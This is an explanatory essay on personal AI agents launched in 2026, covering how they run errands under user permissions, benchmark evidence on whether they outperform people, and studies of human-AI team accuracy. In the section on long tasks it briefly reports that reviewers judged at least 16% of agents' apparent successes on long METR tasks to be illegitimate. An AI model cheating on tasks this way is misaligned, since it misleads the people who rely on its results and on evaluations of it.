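# Personal AI agents that outperform their users, and what follows if everyone has one

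## What a personal AI agent is

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person as well as answering their questions. It can find and buy a plane ticket, write and send a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, or bargain over a used car. The user is the person the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies and runs the agent, and a platform is any shop, marketplace, app or operating system that the agent must go through to complete a task. Delegation means giving the agent a decision or a task, with or without a final check by the user. Until mid-2026, these agents were mostly a research topic and a hobby. Then the largest AI companies began offering them to the public.

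### Chatbots, assistants and agents

A chatbot produces text, and the user has to act on it. If a colleague sends an awkward email, a chatbot can draft a reply, but the user has to copy, correct and send it. An agent can both write the reply and send it. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes an agent that receives a colleague's message, works out what the user might want to say and sends the answer on its own.

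"Assistant" is an older and looser word than "agent". For more than a decade it mostly meant Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, which match a spoken request to one of a limited set of functions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses "advanced" assistants to mean roughly what companies now sell as agents: systems that people address in ordinary language and whose function is "to plan and execute sequences of actions" for a user, in line with the user's expectations. This definition would exclude a system that plans and acts but misreads its user, though most people would still call that system an agent, if a bad one.

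Unlike other software, an agent chooses the steps between a request and its result. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on the economics of AI agents, illustrates this with an economist who needs to survey earlier research. A search engine for academic papers finds them but leaves the thinking to the economist. If the economist uploads some papers and asks for a summary, the software still works only on what it has received. Google's Deep Research takes a request in plain language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report, without needing approval for each step. A personal AI agent goes further by acting outside the conversation, such as by buying a ticket, sending a letter or arranging a new contract.

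### One errand from start to finish

Suppose a woman pays $60 a month for a phone contract she signed three years ago. She asks her agent to lower the bill without changing her number.

The agent begins by turning that sentence into a plan. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text it is given. Other software gives the model the instruction, carries out the next step the model writes, and returns the result, repeating the cycle until the job is finished or stuck. Here the plan might be to find out what she pays and how much data she uses, check for an exit fee, collect rival offers, ask her current carrier to match the best one, and switch if it refuses. Meta's agent, Muse, also makes its own plan and does the job once the user has authorized it, according to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck,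 2026). Before authorizing her own agent's plan, the woman can remove the switch, perhaps because only her current carrier has a signal at her mother's house.

To carry out the plan, the agent needs tools, which are other programs that the model can operate. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, lists "lowering a bill" as one use. So the agent opens her old bills, reads the carriers' price pages and starts a chat with her carrier's customer service.

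Muse needs permission to do any of this. Users choose which apps it connects to and how much it may do in each, so the woman can let it read her email but not send any. Her passwords are stored separately, and the agent can use them to log in but cannot see them. A second program, Sentinel, stands between Muse and the internet. It separates read access from write access, puts time limits on permissions, and lets low-risk tasks through but stops for approval before anything consequential (Constantin, 2026: *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*).

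An agent that remembers past conversations needs shorter instructions. If a user mentioned in spring that she would spend August in Canada, the agent can rule out contracts that charge extra there without being told again. But its memory can also be out of date, since she may have canceled the trip without telling it. Muse's users can tell it to forget particular things, but this helps only if they know what it has remembered.

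The carrier takes two days to reply. The agent keeps working after she closes the app and comes back with two offers. Her current carrier will charge $45 a month if she commits for a year. A rival charges $40 with no commitment but has weaker coverage. She chooses the first, and the agent accepts it on her behalf. If the new contract had required a payment, Muse could have made it through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that hides her real card number behind a single-use one. Afterward she can read a log of everything the agent did.

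She can therefore intervene through the instruction, the plan and the permissions, at any moment while the work is running, and at the final approval. The approval matters most, because she cannot cancel a bad contract by reading about it in a log. But she does not see every action before it happens. In Muse, Sentinel asks her only "when needed." Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a rival agent that also checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and whose actions pass through a classifier, an automated filter meant to block steps the user did not ask for. A user's control thus depends partly on how well a second piece of software distinguishes serious actions from trivial ones. Almost all of these details come from the providers' own launch material, which describes how the products should work and contains no measurements of how often an agent completes an errand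 like this one correctly.

### From research idea to consumer product

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google Research, published their study in April 2024, when the systems they had in mind barely existed. They expected assistants built on general-purpose models to become deeply involved in work, education and private life, and much of their study was about what would happen when very many people had one. They thought assistants might find new common ground between people, or might fail to coordinate and leave everyone worse off. They also argued that access should stay broad and that designers should consider people who never use an assistant. A year later, Shahidi and colleagues remarked that the product did not yet exist, at least in the form they were imagining.

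By then, some expert users in San Francisco, New York and London were already assembling their own agents to book restaurants and tennis courts, evaluate health insurance plans and even run cafes, according to Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Colville says personal agents became a consumer product in mid-2026, and since then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released ones that don't require such expertise.

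Google's personal AI agent is Gemini Spark. After a limited introduction earlier in the year, Google opened it on July 24 to Pro subscribers in the US and to subscribers on the costlier Ultra plan everywhere except the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). Spark carries out linked tasks using the user's own accounts and passwords, and by early August it had reached 160 countries (Belfiore, 2026, *Gemini Spark*).

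Meta launched Muse on September 8 for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It has a free tier, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month. Three weeks later OpenAI introduced Dots. Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a progression from ChatGPT, which began by answering questions, to a version called ChatGPT Work, which took on long jobs across apps and files, to Dots, which carry on after the user has closed the chat. Dots were at first a feature of OpenAI's more expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company extended them to the cheaper Plus plan and began releasing them in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots can now sign in to websites, and users can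 watch, stop or redirect them in a new view. On the same day Plus subscribers in the US gained a wallet feature for purchases, each of which the user must approve.

Anthropic's Claude Duet, announced on October 21, is the most restricted of these, with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the US. Anthropic designed it for professionals and small business owners. It sends a brief each morning on what needs attention across the user's apps, and takes on tasks from scheduling meetings to building sales forecasts. The last two agents on Colville's list are Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok Bot.

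Providers want agents to handle much more than phone bills. In an August essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "everyone will have an exceptionally capable personal agent" that would work around the clock on its owner's health, career, finances and relationships. ABC News noted that critics derided the essay as fantastical. But the premise that everyone will have an agent is worth taking seriously, because some of the benefits that an agent brings to its first users may disappear once everyone has one.

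### Some ideas from economics

In economics, the principal is the person an agent acts for. Here, that is the user. The principal-agent problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. For example, a real estate agent on commission may prefer a quick sale to a good one, and the homeowner doesn't hear the agent's phone calls.

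An AI agent changes the principal-agent problem in two ways. First, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, the textbook version assumes the principal's wishes are known and deals with how to stop the agent from shirking. An AI agent also has to find out what the principal wants. Second, the provider becomes a third party. It decides how the software behaves and might earn a commission, even though the software itself does not.

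Transaction costs are the time and money people spend on finding and comparing deals, then negotiating and enforcing them. They explain why the woman in the example put up with a $60 contract for three years. The new contract saves her $15 a month, or $180 over the year. If comparing and haggling would have taken her five hours, and she values an hour at $40, the errand would have cost her $200 and she was right not to bother. With an agent she spends half an hour, worth $20, and comes out $160 ahead, less whatever she pays for the agent. She gains this even if the agent haggles no better than she does. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that people will use agents to improve on decisions they would otherwise make badly, but also to get decisions of similar or even lower quality for far less effort.

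Surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $9,000 for a used car and the owner would accept $8,000, the surplus is $1,000, and the price determines how they split it. At $8,300, the buyer gains $700 and the seller $300. If a better agent gets the seller $8,700, $400 shifts from the buyer to the seller and the total stays the same. Agents can increase the total gain by lowering transaction costs. If arranging the sale would cost the two of them $1,200 in time and trouble, there is no sale. If agents cut that cost to $200, the sale can go ahead and leave them $800 better off in total.

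The last distinction is between an absolute gain, which is worth having whatever other people have, and a positional advantage, which exists only because others have less of the same thing. Booking tennis courts, as Colville's expert users had their agents do, can involve both. If a club releases one Saturday court at midnight and forty members want it, the first member to get an agent wins it every week. Once all forty have equally good agents, that advantage is gone, and thirty-nine members still go without a court. But nobody has to stay up until midnight, which is an absolute gain for everyone. Many benefits mix the two, and it can be hard to tell in what proportion. The saving on the phone contract looks absolute, but less so if discounts for people who complain are affordable only because most customers never do.

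### Four separate questions

The phone contract also raises several questions about agents that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the agent outperforms the woman, meaning that it gets better results than she would on this kind of task under the same conditions. The second is whether it serves her, since an agent could be superb at finding contracts and still favor the carrier that pays its provider. The third is how she fares relative to other people. Her neighbor may subscribe to a stronger agent and get a better price from the same carrier on the same day, which widens the gap between them even though her own agent has helped her. The fourth is what happens when everyone has an agent. If every customer's agent asks for a discount every month, carriers will presumably change how they set prices. Shahidi and colleagues warn that adopting an agent can be rational for each person and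 still lead to a poor result for all of them together. An experiment in which an agent haggles better than most people is good evidence on the first question, but it is little help in predicting what a phone contract will cost once everyone's agent is haggling.

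## Whether an AI can outperform the person it serves

An agent can write better letters than its user and still pick worse presents for her mother, so it makes sense to compare them task by task. In such a comparison, both do the same tasks with the same information, and independent judges compare the results without knowing who produced which. The agent outperforms her on the tasks where the judges prefer its result. The share of tasks on which it does so means little without a record of how much time and money each of them spent.

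Say a self-employed gardener has twenty desk tasks in a month: twelve emails, four quotes for new jobs, three reminders about unpaid invoices and a tax form. Judges prefer the agent's version to hers for nine emails, one quote, all three reminders and the tax form. That is 14 out of 20, or 70%. But most of her income depends on the quotes. If quotes count for 70% of the score and each of the other three kinds of task counts for 10%, the agent's score falls to 45%.

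The agent did badly on the quotes because she had walked around the gardens and it had only her clients' emails. If she gave it her photos and notes and it then won three quotes out of four, its score would rise to 80%, with or without the weights. The 80% would measure ability, because she and the agent would have the same information, but the 45% is a better guide to what would happen if she handed over her desk work tomorrow. Most published tests give the person and the AI the same material, so they come closer to measuring ability.

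The answer also depends on whom the agent is compared with. On the tax form, it might easily beat the gardener, tie with an ordinary accountant and lose to the best tax lawyer in the country. If the gardener can't afford an accountant, the agent is useful to her as long as it does better than she would.

### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The study's test, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file reveals only what they ask for.

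MAI-DxO runs one language model in five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one that looks for cheaper tests. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, ordered several tests for nerve disorders and ended with a vague mixture of causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and missing teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and confirmed scurvy.

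On the hard cases, Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Doctors working from memory were right 22% of the time, and doctors who could use textbooks and search the web were right 36% of the time. On a separate set of typical emergency department cases, the tool scored 80% and the doctors 47%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The tool did about equally well on both sets, but the doctors did better on the typical one, so its lead shrank from 47 points (over the doctors who could look things up) to 33, which is the relevant figure for an ordinary patient.

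The study tested only general practitioners and general internists. Hospitals usually send cases like the hard ones to specialists or teams of specialists, so the study doesn't show whether the AI outperforms the best experts. A patient with no medical training would presumably get almost none of the hard cases right, so an agent with this ability would outperform its user by far more than it outperforms the doctors.

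The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Doctors don't normally diagnose people by typing questions to a computer, which may have lowered their scores. An earlier study in *Science* came closer to practice by using the charts of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Across the study's tasks, an older OpenAI model included the correct diagnosis or something close to it about 80% of the time, according to M3 Global Research. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that the model consistently outperformed physicians. But Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language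 model* that the study tested second opinions. The model did not have to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for and what they cannot yet rule out. Researchers can also compare costs, and MAI-DxO's estimated costs were between a third and a half of the doctors'.

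IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the diagnostic ability of Microsoft's system came from the underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of roles added to it. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are general-purpose models, so a personal AI agent built on either one could have a good part of the same ability without special medical software.

### Mathematics

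Comparing AI with the best experts is easier in mathematics, because an open problem is one that no expert has solved. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had already helped to solve long-standing problems before its release, and the company published two further results on the gaps between prime numbers when it released the model. Astra also scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Because a proof is either correct or incorrect, this comparison depends much less on the judges' taste than a comparison of two sales presentations does.

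AI has outperformed every mathematician who tried these problems, and therefore nearly every user. This is strong evidence of its accuracy on problems someone has already stated, but weaker evidence of its ability to decide which problems are worth stating.

### Paid professional work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on work such as legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Expert graders compare a model's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate one as better than, as good as or worse than the other (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*). When the benchmark came out in September 2025, graders rated the leading model's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, and models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster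 (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that the win rate against professionals had reached 70.9% by December.

Scores since then are harder to interpret. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and a nine-point lead means that judges would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. The ratings show that the best models are nearly tied, but they don't measure how far ahead of a professional those models are.

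AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In the newest results, published less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

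One project was to make a 3D model and realistic pictures of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models but had crude prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was a misshapen block.

Failures also raise the cost of each acceptable result. For the index, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, because about five out of six attempts failed. The professionals' work was worth about $580 a project on average. Fable 5's actual cost per acceptable result is lower than $950, since many attempts stopped short of the limit, but somebody would also have to spend time working out which results were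 acceptable.

Software cannot yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to spot the fake bathroom, and operating professional software is one of the things current models do worst.

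GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produce different results partly because they cover different work. Few occupations in GDPval involve animating films, for example. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* adds that GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications, whereas the index uses the vaguer briefs that freelancers receive. Both figures can be right, and a user has more reason to trust her agent with a sales forecast than with a ring design.

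### Long tasks

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, length means the time that a human expert needs, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. In simplified form, the chance of success is

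1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the expert's time, h is the horizon and k controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and k equal to 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks but only 20% of 48-hour ones.

METR measured a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of two hours, and GPT-2 had one of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. By its last listed update, in May 2026, some models had reached that limit. Long tasks also give agents more chances to cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate.

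The people in METR's comparison are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they know no more about the task than the agent does. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An agent that matches them could still be much slower and clumsier than someone who has run the same project for years. This matters for personal AI agents because most users have long experience managing their own affairs.

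### Where people still do better

When a user outperforms her agent, the agent may lack an ability, information about her, or access to something it needs. Repeating the task with one change can show which. If the agent succeeds once she tells it the missing facts, it lacked information. If it succeeds once she gives it a password, it lacked access. If it still fails with all the information and access she has, it lacks the ability.

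AI agents still struggle to use computers partly because they lack the ability. OpenAI promotes Astra for filling out online forms and updating customer records, but it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scores 70.2%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. Both models fail more than a quarter of the test even though it gives them the files and programs. Current models also fail at some tasks that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, though they finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

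Another ability is knowing what one doesn't know, and people are often better at it than AI. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on a test of factual knowledge, meaning that when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51% of the time instead of admitting it didn't know. Its predecessor's rate was 92%. A user who doesn't know her exit fee will usually look it up.

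Missing context explains other failures. Human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests, because the changes were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. An experienced member of the project would know even the unwritten conventions. The gardener's quotes are another example. But a good agent can ask for missing context, so an agent that never thinks to ask about the slope of the lawn lacks ability as well as context.

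Benchmarks rarely test whether an agent can get access to what a task requires, because their designers usually provide it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional applications. In ordinary use, an agent may find that a website blocks it or that a landlord only takes phone calls. OpenAI's Dots gained the ability to sign in to websites in December 2026, which presumably let them do errands that their underlying model was already capable of handling. Some access is harder to provide, since an agent cannot, for example, press on the abdomen of a patient with stomach pain.

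### Whether benchmarks flatter AI

Benchmarks need a clear request and a result that someone can score, and much of life has neither. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this objection to GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. Even the freelance projects, which have vaguer briefs, begin after someone has decided what to commission and gathered the files. METR's own research supports the objection. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automated tests.

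One reply is to look at how people spend their own money. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarizes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, which followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through nearly 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to be giving more weight to price and less to who does this work.

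Small, simple jobs have declined most. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In 2025, writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. These are raw declines, and some of the fall must have causes other than AI.

The clients in these figures had real needs that nobody had simplified for a benchmark, so the figures answer part of the objection. But they are not evidence that AI's work is better than a freelancer's. A shop owner may accept a duller product description because it costs almost nothing and arrives at once. She also knows her product and corrects the draft, so the result comes from a person and an AI working together. Some clients also regret using AI. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, describes rapid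 growth in jobs repairing AI output, although freelancers complain that clients offer too little for the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but it fits a market in which AI takes over the simple jobs and people are paid for the complicated ones.

### When AI might match experts in most fields

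Forecasters disagree about this, partly because they disagree about how much to infer from METR's trend. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert estimates that it has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours, just under four doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Agents would reach month-long software tasks around mid-2027 at the faster pace and in spring 2028 at the slower one. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* gives a wider range, from 2027 to 2031.

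*METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, goes further and argues that the faster pace suggests a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It also predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that recent gains came from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and that this expansion cannot continue once such training takes up a sizable part of the computing budget.

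METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, that field is ten doublings behind, or three and a half years at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one. Two people who agree about software can therefore still differ by years in their forecasts for "most fields". Forecasts based on published scores may also start too low, since AI companies have stronger models they haven't released.

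The Center for AI Safety doubts that time horizons are the right tool here at all. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer, so forecasting how long a task AI can handle does little to predict when it will design an acceptable ring. But the best score on the index, which covers much of the work that time horizons leave out, also rose more than sixfold in under a year.

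## What the person contributes when the agent is better

An agent can outperform its user overall and still make mistakes she would have avoided. She may be a worse judge of phone contracts but know which carrier has a signal at her mother's house. But she doesn't know in advance which of the agent's answers are mistakes, and if she changes too many answers, she makes the results worse.

### When a weaker judge improves a stronger one

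Suppose an agent checks a user's bills, bookings and forms, and she overrides it whenever she thinks it is wrong. Their joint accuracy is

team accuracy = agent accuracy + share overridden × (user's accuracy on overridden cases − agent's accuracy on them)

An agent working alone might get 90 of 100 decisions right. One user overrides 20 of them. She corrects four errors, changes 15 right answers to wrong ones and replaces one wrong answer with another, so she and the agent together get 79 right. A second user overrides only six. She also corrects four errors and replaces one wrong answer with another, but she changes only one right answer to a wrong one, so she and the agent get 93 right.

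Researchers call accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Both users in the example accept five of the agent's ten errors, so they over-rely equally. The 14-point gap between them comes entirely from under-reliance. A test that counted only the errors they caught would score them equally, which is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that such tests must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

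A user who is less accurate than her agent overall can still help if she is more accurate on the cases where she overrides it. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override. If she is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the agent is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the agent will be right on 27 of those. If she overrides it every time they disagree, the team scores 70%, the same as she would score alone. She needs some further reason to think the agent is wrong, such as a fact it doesn't have. She also has less to gain as agents improve. If the agent is right on 99 questions out of 100, she can correct only one error, and changing one right answer to a wrong one cancels that gain.

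In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict, which the researchers had arranged to be right 75% of the time. They overrode 30.5% of the verdicts. This corrected an error in 9.7% of all decisions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 20.8%, so people scored about 64%, 11 points less than if they had always agreed with the AI. They had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected 39% of the wrong verdicts and 28% of the right ones, but they still lost accuracy overall because right verdicts were three times as common.

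More information helped a little, mostly by making people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, scored 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They were especially likely to accept a verdict when the photographs and specifications supported the same answer, although in this experiment such verdicts were no more likely to be right.

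### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of which used AI from before ChatGPT. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

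The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the papers. They covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Sometimes the person was better, so the result doesn't justify leaving everything to AI. It does mean that a user can do much better with an agent than without one while making the agent less accurate than it would be alone.

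Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, which was not significantly higher than the 74% scored by those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Later trials found larger benefits for doctors. In a 2026 trial, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

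Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. The doctors answered questions and could revise each answer after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question, and even after revising, the doctors did no better than the AI.

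When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The samples are small, but a user probably shouldn't be much reassured when her agent attaches a link to its recommendation. She has to check whether the page proves the point or is merely on the same subject.

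Supervision worked better in a cardiology trial. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease, with and without a language model (*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* outlines the design). *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists made fewer errors with the model than without it, although they judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually caught these hallucinations, which cardiologists are much more likely to notice than patients are.

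Expertise does not guarantee good use of AI, however. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that AI suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied quiz teams that could consult AI, a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak ones accepted bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance. Overall, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and abandoned 1.7% of their own correct answers for a wrong one. Under-reliance was therefore the more common error, as it was with the used cars.

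Even people who use AI well may have few corrections to offer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, with members of the public on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to about 78%. Choosing between them by their stated confidence gained 0.4 percentage points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

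The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models make different errors, and some of these cancel out. A user and her agent are a group of two, so there is no majority when they disagree. She could ask a second agent to break the tie, but both agents might make the same mistake. When the AIs in the quiz agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time.

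### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question, but they can also do separate parts of a task. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, whether the results were measured against people alone or against the better of the two. They caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labor may not have been the cause.

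Economists' argument for dividing work even when one party is better at everything rests on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less of something else than the other party would. The self-employed gardener's agent, for example, might now have her photos and notes, write quotes as good as hers, and be faster at both of her main desk tasks.

| | Emails per hour | Quotes per hour | Emails given up per quote |
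|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Gardener | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Her subscription includes one hour of agent time a day, and she has three hours for desk work. If the agent writes the quotes and she answers emails, they finish six quotes and nine emails. If they swap, they still finish six quotes but answer 30 emails. They get more done because she takes the job at which she is less far behind, since the agent is ten times as fast as she is at emails but only three times as fast at quotes.

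This depends on the agent's hour being scarce. Suppose the gardener can rent a second copy for $3 an hour. The copy writes the six quotes in an hour, so her three hours at the desk save her $3, or $1 an hour. If the price falls to 30 cents, they save her ten cents an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in quotes, but it tells her only which desk job to choose if she is going to do one. It doesn't guarantee that the job is worth her time. (What cheap copies do to wages is a separate question.)

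For now, providers limit how much work each subscriber's agent can do, and someone may have to check the copies' work. The argument also covers only work that a copy can do. Software can't prune the client's hedge, so the gardener would do better to spend those three hours outdoors. Her contribution then depends less on what she is relatively good at than on what she can offer that is still scarce, which might be her hands, her clients' trust, or something she has noticed and not written down.

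### Whose ends count

The override formula works for questions that have the same right answer for everyone, such as whether a bill contains a mistake. It doesn't apply to whether a user should pay $5 more a month for better coverage, because that depends on how much she minds losing her signal. The agent may be much better than she is at finding contracts and predicting her bill, but the goals are hers to choose, just as a client who knows little law still decides whether to settle a case.

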